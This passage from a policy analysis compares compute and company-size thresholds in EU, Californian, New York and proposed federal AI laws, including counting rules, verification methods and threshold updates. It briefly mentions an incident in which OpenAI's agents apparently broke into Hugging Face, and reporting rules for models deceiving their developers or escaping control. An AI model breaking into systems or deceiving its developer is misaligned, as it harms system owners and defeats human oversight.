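The duties still apply while the Commission considers the company's arguments. If the Commission intends to reject them, it must first send the company a draft decision and hear the company's response. A rejection confirms that the duties applied from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

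As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a company attempting a rebuttal. This is only weak evidence that none has, because companies submit these documents through EU SEND, a confidential system described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. If outsiders estimate that a well-known model used far more than 10^25 operations, but the model is missing from that list, its absence would suggest that its developer had argued successfully.

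### Designation below the threshold

To designate a model below 10^25, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or a stand-in for it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example
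- benchmark results, autonomy, the ability to learn new tasks and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The annex doesn't give these criteria weights or require a model to meet all of them. In its guidance on AI agents, the European Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". A small, cheap model that works unusually well as an agent is therefore an obvious candidate for designation, whatever its training compute. Designation is also the Act's main way of dealing with distilled models, whose compute totals leave out most of the computation that produced their abilities.

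A designated company can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the company must wait another six months to ask again.

The Commission can also designate a model because its developer should have notified the Commission and didn't. The developer's duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, rather than from when the Commission informs the company, as in an ordinary designation. The developer may also have to pay a fine.

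### The American clause

The American texts have no comparable procedure. Once a foundation model passes 10^26 operations, a company cannot avoid coverage by showing that the model is harmless or out of date. All four texts below count the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as those in the original training run.

| Text | Date | Status in December 2026 | Main difference in coverage |
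|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The model for the other three |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; final version signed 27 March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Requires a link to New York; exempts academic research at universities |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted 6 July 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; many duties start in 2028 | Same compute clause |
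| Federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Bill; referred to House committees | "Substantial" modifications; doesn't mention intended compute |

The bill that New York's legislature originally passed covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute. The governor's amendments replaced this test with California's approach. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, finds the definitions in the two laws identical apart from the New York link and the university exemption. The link requires that a company develop, deploy or operate the model at least partly in New York, which hardly narrows the law for a chatbot on the open internet.

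The clause covers "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't avoid the threshold by training with whole numbers, which some chips process very quickly. The EU's Act mentions only floating-point operations. The guidelines tell developers to ignore differences in precision but don't address integers. If integer training became common, the Commission would have to explain why integer operations should count.

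In its compute clause, the U.S. House of Representatives bill replaces California's "material modifications" with "substantial modification", which creates a small problem. Elsewhere, the bill defines a substantial modification of a frontier model as a significant change in how a company deploys it, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Releasing weights requires no training. The compute clause almost certainly means further training, and a court would probably read it that way, but the wording would be easy to fix.

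### Where the totals differ

The American clause gives no counting rules beyond those for the training run and later modifications, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation of its wording.

| Compute spent on | EU, for 10^25 | US, for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| The main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Unclear |
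| Failed experiments | Exempt | Probably doesn't count |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Exempt | Probably doesn't count |
| Safety tests | Exempt | Probably doesn't count |
| Another company's earlier training of the same model | Counts towards the new model | Counts towards the model, but perhaps not for the company |

Synthetic data is the gap most likely to matter. A developer might use 9.5 × 10^25 operations for training and another 10^25 to have an older model write practice problems. The EU's method counts both, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. An American lawyer could argue that writing the problems was preparation, like collecting books, and not part of the "training run". The opposite view is also reasonable, since the developer bought that compute only to improve the model. Whether the company has any duties under the American laws depends on which view is adopted.

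Read literally, California's law could cover a model but none of the companies that trained it. Suppose one company releases an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another company trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the modified model appears to be a frontier model. But the law's definition of a frontier developer also depends on how much compute the company itself has used or intends to use on the model. The first company stayed under the threshold and the second used only a fifth of it, so neither would qualify.

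The FRONTIER bill might cover the second company, because its definition of a developer refers to the model's total compute, which includes the original training run. That depends on whether adding a fifth of the compute counts as having "trained" the model. The EU avoids this question with a separate test for downstream modifiers, based on how much compute they add relative to the original training run.

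### Planning, starting and releasing

In the EU, a developer's first duty is to give notice once it knows a model will pass 10^25 operations, which can be before training begins. The other systemic-risk duties continue throughout the model's life. Keeping a model private may not avoid these duties, as Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026).

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers, before training a model, to have safety protocols, cybersecurity and a way to shut the model down completely. *California’s SB 53*, an analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the legislature dropped those requirements from the 2025 law and focused on the point of release.

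Because California counts intended compute, coverage in the worked example depends on what the company planned. If it always meant to add the 7 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the law covers it from the start of the 53-day run. If it first meant to stop at 3.6 × 10^25 and later decided to add the reinforcement learning, the law covers it only from that decision.

Intentions are unreliable evidence of how much compute a company will use. A company that wants to stay below a threshold of 10^26 operations can honestly plan to use 9.5 × 10^25, then approve more chips later depending on how training goes.

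The FRONTIER bill applies to a company that has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" on more than 10^26 operations. The bill doesn't mention intended compute, and its wording is less clear than California's. Halfway through a planned run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the model hasn't reached the threshold, so it is uncertain whether the company has begun training a frontier model or a foundation model that will become one. If the bill covered the company only after the model passed the threshold, the word "initiated" would be almost pointless, which is a good reason to reject that reading.

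The federal bill would require large developers to publish their safety framework within a year of the bill becoming law or within 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later. A company could easily train and release its first frontier model before that deadline.

### Who checks the number

In each of these systems, the developer calculates its own total. The EU is best placed to challenge that total. A notification must include the figure and the method behind it, so the Commission can question the specifics. Besides imposing fines, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

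The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the office, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office expected companies to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk, and it sent extra questions to companies with systemic-risk models. The requests show that the office is actively supervising developers, but not that it has recalculated anyone's compute.

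California doesn't require developers to report training compute. Gluck's list of what the transparency report must contain includes the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not compute. A company that estimates its model's training compute at 9.8 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, files nothing, so no official receives the estimate. The attorney general can sue large frontier developers that break the law, but first needs some reason to suspect that a company is one.

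An employee could supply that reason. California protects workers who report violations if their job includes handling the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who schedule training runs know far more about the compute total, but they may not qualify.

New York's act has no whistleblower protection, but it requires large frontier developers to file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services. The department will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which should make a missing company easier to notice. The statement covers ownership and contact details but not compute. The FRONTIER bill would require large developers to hire independent auditors to check whether they follow their safety frameworks, but an auditor who has already accepted that a company is covered has little reason to recalculate its training compute.

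Outsiders can check the compute a developer reports, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU's rules nor Biden's order came with an independent technical method for doing so. The paper then assessed 20 possible hardware mechanisms for governing AI. The most practical one for checking reported compute uses records that cloud companies already keep for billing, including the type of chip and the hours each customer uses. The 53-day run in the example takes about 20 million chip-hours, which would be hard to miss in those records. Billing records are much less useful if the developer owns its data centre or spreads the work across several cloud companies.

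Electricity use gives a rougher check. At up to 700 watts each, 16,000 H100s can consume nearly 270,000 kilowatt-hours a day, while Ansari gives about 3,600 a day for the training of BLOOM, an earlier open language model. A meter would show that something very big was running, but it couldn't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software can do better when the developer cooperates. In one set of tests, classifiers using signals such as power consumption and network traffic identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested them against a developer trying to disguise its work.

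The most direct solution would be a tamper-resistant counter inside each chip. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak protection against someone determined to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, which would take another four years to become common enough to be useful. Even then, a regulator would know only how many operations the chips had performed. It would still have to work out which operations were used to train the model, which to run experiments and which to answer customers' questions.

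## How well training compute picks out the intended models, and how laws move the line

Even a perfectly accurate count of training operations helps a regulator only if the models above the threshold are the ones legislators had in mind. Remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on 4 December 2026 give a reason to doubt that they are. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said these included some that had pushed the frontier of AI capability forward. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figures include reinforcement learning.

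Under California's law, then, most of a leading lab's 2026 models are not frontier models. Anthropic itself is probably still a frontier developer, since one model over the threshold is enough. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that its Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations. But California's safety frameworks and transparency reports cover only frontier models, so a company may have to produce them for its biggest model but not for a smaller one that is nearly as good.

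### What compute has in its favour

Bommasani and colleagues describe a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value. American law has many such rules. The Federal Reserve scrutinises banks more closely if they have at least $250 billion in assets, and labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from some record-keeping duties. A bank with $249 billion may still be risky, but the rule saves supervisors from examining every bank in the country. It works tolerably well if a bank's assets are easy to measure and most of the banks that warrant concern are above the threshold.

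A developer can easily estimate training compute before training begins, and few companies come close enough to a threshold to need a careful estimate. A university lab or an ordinary start-up can tell at once that it is far below the threshold. Epoch AI lists 33 public models, from only 12 developers, that probably used at least 10^25 operations.

It is harder to show that the models worth worrying about are above the compute threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, attributed AI progress mostly to "scaling", meaning the use of more resources in training, and concluded that the frontier models at any moment are generally those trained with the most computing. The analysis named Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one of four modern frontier models. Epoch estimates that training it took 3.4 × 10^25 operations, about a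 third of the threshold in the bill the committee was analysing.

### How many models are above each threshold

Most developers keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so Epoch AI has to estimate it. Where it can, it calculates compute as a developer would, from the model's parameter count and amount of training data, or from the chips used and the training time. Otherwise, it fits a curve relating compute to test scores for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score.

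Epoch tested this method by hiding the true figures for some known models and estimating them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is over the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is under it. Even with this error, the results indicate that compute and test scores are correlated, at least among models of similar efficiency. Epoch restricted the comparison to fairly efficient models and didn't use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the relationship may be different for them.

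Epoch rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. It lists another 22 models that are probably below 10^25 but can't be confidently ruled out. One of the 33 is Inflection-2.5, whose developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch still put the model at 10^25 because it outperforms a predecessor that used that much. This assumes that a better model must have taken at least as much compute, which critics of thresholds deny.

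Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26. Several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate. McCandlish says outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the initial training of the Opus 4 series, but lowered the figure after the announcement.

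The list ends with models from mid-2025, so the only numbers for the period since then are forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of each year's largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then spreads the year's other models out below the largest one, following the pattern since 2010, and counts how many exceed a given threshold. It did this for three scenarios:

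| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 | Cost of the largest chip cluster in 2030 | Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion | 3 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion | 11 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion | 56 |

These figures cover only "notable" models, such as ones that set records or that many people use. At a much lower threshold, 10^23, Epoch knew of at least 324 models in 2025 but considered only 156 of them notable. Epoch also counts a model and its later versions as one if they share an original training run, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, are a single entry. A regulator that requires a separate report for each release would receive more reports than Epoch's totals suggest.

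On the other hand, in the median scenario the largest training run grows 4.6-fold every year. Starting from Grok 3 in February 2025, two years of that growth would bring the largest run to nearly 10^28 operations. One lab has now said it repeatedly reached the frontier with less than a hundredth of that. Other companies may well have used far more compute, but the projection of 30 models looks less reliable than it did in 2025.

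More models exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 foundation models will exceed it by the end of 2028.

The Center for Data Innovation treats numbers like these as a failure in themselves. When the Biden administration chose 10^26 in 2023, no model on the market had reached it, and the Center argues that a threshold meant for a handful of systems is on course to capture a couple of hundred. Whether that is bad depends on what the threshold is for. If legislators want to watch the few leading labs, it should rise as everyone's training runs grow. But California's act is about mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, and a model that can help someone make a nerve agent is no less dangerous once a rival releases a better one. On that view, if 200 models are dangerous,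 the law should cover all of them. Better methods also let developers reach the same dangerous capability with less compute, so the threshold should then fall over time unless society's defences improve just as quickly.

### Better models from the same compute

Epoch estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. A Claude model trained on just under 10^26 operations used less than five times as much computing. The California committee's analysis had repeated a projection that by 2026 some models would take about 100 times as much computing as in 2023. Some may have used that much, but Anthropic evidently didn't need to in order to stay at the frontier. McCandlish credits much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research on them, even if training runs don't get much bigger.

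A compute threshold would be easier to defend if all companies had the same algorithms, because better algorithms would then improve every training run and the largest run would still produce the best model. But companies guard their algorithms closely, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If it is right, a single compute threshold is stricter on a less efficient lab than on a more efficient one with an equally capable model.

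The answer also doesn't address change over time. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach this year then takes 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Under a fixed compute threshold, the first company to reach the capability would have to report it, but later companies could reach it without reporting, even though the danger is the same.

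The EU and American totals count an operation spent on reinforcement learning the same as one spent on predicting text, though it may add more capability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, offers some evidence of this. The best score has risen almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before, and Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincides with reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also found that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. The timing doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the faster rise, because labs changed many other things in the same period.

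The objection about distillation has the least satisfying answer, because the EU's counting rules leave the large model's training out of the small model's total. The Center for Data Innovation adds that developers can get similar results by compressing or trimming a model, so models with identical capabilities may face different rules. When one company makes both models, it is reasonable to reply that the law already covers the large one and that its developer will have assessed the dangerous capabilities before anyone copies them. That reply is poor if a second company distils the first company's model and releases the result with weaker safeguards. New York's legislature originally covered distilled models explicitly, but the March 2026 amendments removed that clause.

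A trained model also performs better if it produces many answers and picks the best, or reasons for much longer before it replies, and neither adds to its training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability which would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24 if the model uses more compute when it runs. That figure is an illustration, not a measurement, but the general point is sound. Ansari adds that a fairly ordinary model can become a powerful agent once someone gives it tools and a persistent memory, and that developers can shrink capable models to fit on consumer hardware. Lawmakers should therefore expect some capable models to fall below a threshold. None of the threshold regimes that Ansari compares attaches any duty to the compute a model uses when it runs.

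Inference costs money every time, and someone who gets dangerous results only by running a model for thousands of hours will usually rent the chips from a cloud company that keeps records. Ansari looked for ways to use this and rated 20 methods of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI at the moment of use, 15 of which rely on technology already in commercial service. But the ratings hold only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill, and no method was adequate against a company with the resources of a state behind it. Inference is also harder to monitor than training, because a cloud provider sees a few very long training jobs but a huge number of small inference requests, many of them from other software, and inspecting those requests means looking at what people ask. None of this covers a model that someone has downloaded and runs at home.

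Researchers disagree about how strong the case for compute thresholds still is. Hooker, whom Ansari cites as the harshest critic, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute doesn't reliably bring more risk. Pistillo and colleagues accept thresholds as practical as long as regulators also test capabilities and monitor models after release. Erben and colleagues defend the EU's threshold and propose ways to measure and update it, but they cover only training compute. Ansari is near the middle, arguing that compute is a useful first screen but can't support a whole regulatory regime on its own.

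Hooker's claim is probably too strong for comparisons within one company in one year, but it seems right for comparisons across years and between companies. That is a problem for a statute with a single compute threshold, which has to work across years and companies.

### Lowering the number

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers, IT之家 reports. The lower threshold would have covered 33 models on Epoch's mid-2025 list instead of two, before any test of company size. It would also match the EU's figure, and limiting it to large developers would exempt small companies that train large models.

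A leading company that asks for wider regulation invites suspicion. McCandlish responds that the lower threshold would probably burden Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because its efficient training leaves more of its models between the two thresholds. The argument is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it while competitors keep their training compute totals secret.

McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation. In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A lower threshold might not have changed much in California, because SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its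 own developer is reportable only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. The law "encourages" but doesn't require reports of incidents with models below the threshold.

Lowering the threshold also helps only for a limited time. If efficiency did triple every year, a tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress, and then the threshold would need to be cut again.

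### Who may change the threshold

In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues advised California to have a mechanism for adjusting the value of a threshold and, if necessary, replacing the measure itself. The EU, California and the federal FRONTIER bill handle updates very differently.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Federal FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | European Commission | Department of Technology advises; the legislature decides | An Under Secretary of Commerce |
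| Direction | Up or down | Up or down, by a new statute | Up only |
| Can the measure change? | Partly; the Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators | Yes, by a new statute | No |
| Timing | When technical change makes it necessary | Advice every year | Review at least every two years |
| If small models become dangerous | Lower the threshold or designate individual models | The department can warn the legislature | The official can decline to raise the threshold |

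The Commission has the strongest power to change the thresholds. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, it can amend them by a delegated act, which is a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so, as the Center for Data Innovation points out. Between amendments, the Commission can designate individual models, so it can cover a small model that proves unexpectedly capable without changing the threshold.

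The EU might struggle with a model that is small and dangerous but behind the frontier, because its definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models. If many small models in 2029 can do what only the best one could do in 2026, including whatever made that model alarming, the Commission could lower the threshold to 10^24 to catch them. But each developer could then try to rebut the presumption by showing, truthfully, that its model is well short of the 2029 state of the art. Designation might not solve this either, since it requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission could rely on "impact" and point to how widely the small models had spread, but that would stretch a definition written for models at the frontier.

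California's approach got weaker at each stage. The vetoed SB 1047 would have set up a Board of Frontier Models that could update the law's scope by regulation. An earlier version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns and replaced it with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology. The same amendments limited the bill to models over the compute threshold and raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

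A reasonable argument for leaving the decision with the legislature is that moving the line changes who has to obey the law, and voters can hold elected members to account for that in a way they can't with an official. The drawback is delay. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, four weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, so it will have recent evidence. But if it recommends 10^25, the threshold won't change until both houses pass a bill and the governor signs it. Companies that would become subject to the law have a strong incentive to fight that bill.

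The FRONTIER bill is the strangest of the three, because the power it gives the Under Secretary doesn't fit the purpose. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary must set the thresholds to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't, and must consider advances in algorithms and hardware, the changing cost of training, and inflation. If the concern is danger, better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the Under Secretary may only "increase" it.

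Suppose that in 2028 a company trains a model using 3 × 10^25 operations, and tests show that it gives real help with biological weapons. The bill requires the Under Secretary to review the threshold at least every two years to determine whether an increase is warranted. The Under Secretary would conclude that it is not and publish that conclusion on the department's website, and the company would still have no obligations under the bill. Only Congress could change that, while raising the threshold would take only a regulation and a wait of at least 180 days after its final publication.

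A power to raise the threshold but not lower it protects companies from an agency that keeps extending its reach, and sponsors may need that assurance to get votes. It makes sense if the only likely mistake is a threshold that comes to cover hundreds of harmless models over time. McCandlish's figures suggest that a threshold is at least as likely to end up missing models it should cover. A bill could give companies much of the same protection by allowing reductions but requiring more evidence for them, or by having them lapse after a year unless Congress approved.

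### Measuring models against the best ones

Any fixed number may go out of date, so a legislature could instead define the frontier by comparison with the best current models. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to give this job to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would consult companies, write a "dynamic definition" based on the capabilities that matter for the risks in question, and update it regularly.

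In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define frontier AI as general-purpose AI that performs at most a year behind the best in existence. They use it to recommend which companies should submit to outside audits, with deeper audits for the companies closest to the lead. The definition is precise enough for a recommendation, but a law that imposes fines needs to specify which performance is measured, by whom and on what date.

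If those details are filled in using Epoch's index, a model can lose its frontier status within two days without changing. On 16 December 2025, a model that scored 140 would have counted as frontier because it beat the record from a year earlier, about 137, held by OpenAI's o1-mini. But OpenAI released o1, which scored about 143, on 17 December 2024. By 18 December 2025 that record was also more than a year old, so the same model would have been more than a year behind and no longer counted.

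Measurement error makes this worse. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in November 2025, with a margin running from about 151.5 to 158.4. That range spans nearly 7 points, or half a year of progress at 14 points a year, which is too much uncertainty for a reliable test of whether a model is more or less than one year behind. A broad average may also be the wrong thing to measure. A model could be two years behind in general but at the frontier in virology, which is presumably why the Center for Data Innovation ties its proposal to particular risks.

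The one-year lag has a practical advantage. A developer that starts work in January on a model for release in June can already look up the score that will count, which is the record from the previous June. The EU's definition refers to the most advanced models themselves, so the standard depends on what rivals release in the meantime. Under either definition, the developer can't look up its own model's score.

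A simpler relative rule would rank models by training compute. Epoch AI's database defines a frontier model as one that was in the top 10 by training compute when it came out. In April 2025 Epoch AI used the top 5, so even a relative definition requires someone to choose a number. Ranking keeps the class small. In Epoch's median forecast, about 11 models in 2030 have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, while the cumulative number of models above 10^26 has passed 200. But a company can't work out its rank without its rivals' totals, which are secret, and the ranking has all the weaknesses of compute as a guide to capability.

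The labs are discussing another measure, pretraining loss, which is the average error in a model's text predictions at the end of its first and largest stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published OpenAI's figures first. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

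Loss appeals to lawmakers because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, and developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, as Kaplan points out, it misses everything that reinforcement learning adds, and the index suggests that much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. A law that used loss would also have to specify the text on which it is measured. Children's stories are easier to predict than court judgments, so two companies' figures can't be usefully compared unless both models are tested on the same text.

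A capability test that includes reinforcement learning can only be run on a finished model, so it could not trigger duties that apply during training. It also gives the developer a reason to want a low score, so government testers or independent auditors would need to run it, with enough access to get the model's best performance. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see non-public information such as training processes and how a company allocates its compute, which is far more than most outside testers get.

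A sensible law would probably use a low compute threshold to decide which models someone must test, and the test results to decide which developers have the heavier duties. A developer would know before training that a test was coming, though not how it would turn out. The EU's rebuttable presumption is close to this, except that the developer has to provide the evidence. The main drawback is the amount of testing, since with a threshold of 10^25, the forecast for the end of 2028 implies between 103 and 306 models to test. Someone would also still have to notice distilled models that stay below the threshold.

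## Company-size tests: revenue, training cost and research spending

A low compute threshold covers more companies, including some with little income and no compliance staff. Legislators who rely on compute often add a financial test to spare small developers. They also use it to regulate the company as a whole, because some dangers come from how a lab is run rather than from any one model.

Sparing small developers and regulating whole companies require different laws. To spare small developers, a legislature applies the duties only to companies that meet both the compute test and a financial test. The financial test can then exclude companies but can't add a leading lab whose models stay just below 10^26 operations. To regulate the whole company, a legislature has to replace the compute test with a financial one, or at least make the financial test the main one, and none of the state frontier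 laws does that.

### Training cost

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024), which the governor vetoed that year, covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer would have had to make a reasonable estimate of the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. A lab with its own data centre, or with a discount from a cloud company that had invested in it, would have used the same prices as everyone else.

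On H100 chips at 50% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that costs nearly $170 million, and the cost test doesn't change which models the law covers. At $1.50 an hour, it costs $84 million, so a model would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations before the law covered it. If the price halved again, the model would need 2.4 × 10^26. The cost test therefore raised the compute threshold automatically as computing got cheaper.

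The sponsors added the $100 million test after critics complained that falling prices would make the law cover far more than frontier models, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. But cheaper chips don't make a model safer. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the $100 million figure would have changed only with inflation. With chips at $1.50 an hour, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations would have covered no additional models.

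In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, Governor Newsom objected to the bill's focus on "the most expensive and large-scale models". He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and applies its main duties only to companies with high revenue.

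The bill New York's legislature first passed also had a cost test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a test for the model, which had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. Cooley describes a test for the company, which had to have spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million on compute overall. Both can be right. The $5 million minimum would be redundant for a model that had already cost more than $100 million, so it presumably applied to distilled models, which the original text also covered.

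Governor Hochul complained in her signing memorandum that the bill put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 removed the cost tests and copied California's revenue test. A lab that spent $300 million on training but earned $50 million a year would have faced the full set of duties under the original text, but would face only the lighter duties under the amended one.

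### Annual revenue

SB 53 uses a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue to separate large frontier developers from other frontier developers. According to the committee's analysis, the two tiers are meant to put heavier duties on better-resourced companies while keeping some duties for all frontier developers.

Smaller frontier developers have very light duties. Their transparency reports need only give basic facts about the model and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Only large developers have to set up an internal channel for employees to raise concerns anonymously.

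The revenue test also affects enforcement. According to Gluck's comparison of the two state laws, the California attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from *large* frontier developers. A smaller lab that fails to report a loss of control breaks the law but apparently faces no civil penalty under it. In New York, large frontier developers share the costs of the disclosure programme at the Department of Financial Services, and they can owe $1,000 a day for operating a frontier model without a current filing.

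Revenue is a convenient test because every company already calculates it and auditors often check it. But it is a poor measure of a company's role in AI, because it counts sales of anything. A supermarket group that trains one frontier model becomes a large frontier developer, while a lab funded by investors doesn't, because investment isn't revenue. Accounting treatment can also matter for companies close to the threshold. If customers pay $600 million for a lab's models through a cloud company that keeps 30%, the lab's revenue may be $600 million or $420 million, depending on whether the lab or the cloud company counts as the seller.

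The companies that California's revenue test spares can still pay tens of millions of dollars for one training run, so for now they are mostly well-funded start-ups. That could change if the compute threshold falls. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AB 1, a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 operations. At $1.50 per chip-hour, a run of that size costs about $8 million, which many more companies can afford. A revenue test would then protect more small companies.

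### The FRONTIER bill's two tiers

Congress started from the same place. A June 2026 draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act defined large frontier developers by annual revenue of more than $500 million, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The FRONTIER bill came out of the same effort in July, but its sponsors switched to two tiers that combine revenue with spending:

| | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
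|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual independent audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus a licensed outside assessor with access to its operations and records |

The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the assessor in the top tier would report to the company and the Commerce Department every six months. A company in either tier must also be a frontier developer, with a model above 10^26 operations.

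Under the bill, on the first day of every month, a company adds up its own and its affiliates' spending over the previous 36 months. A new lab that spends $400 million a month passes $1 billion in its third month, and this counts at the next monthly calculation rather than at the end of the calendar year. Because the total covers 36 months, a company also stays in its tier for a while after it cuts spending.

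Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said the bill would cover only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and leave start-ups alone (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The spending test alone does this well, because a struggling start-up would not have spent $1 billion on AI development.

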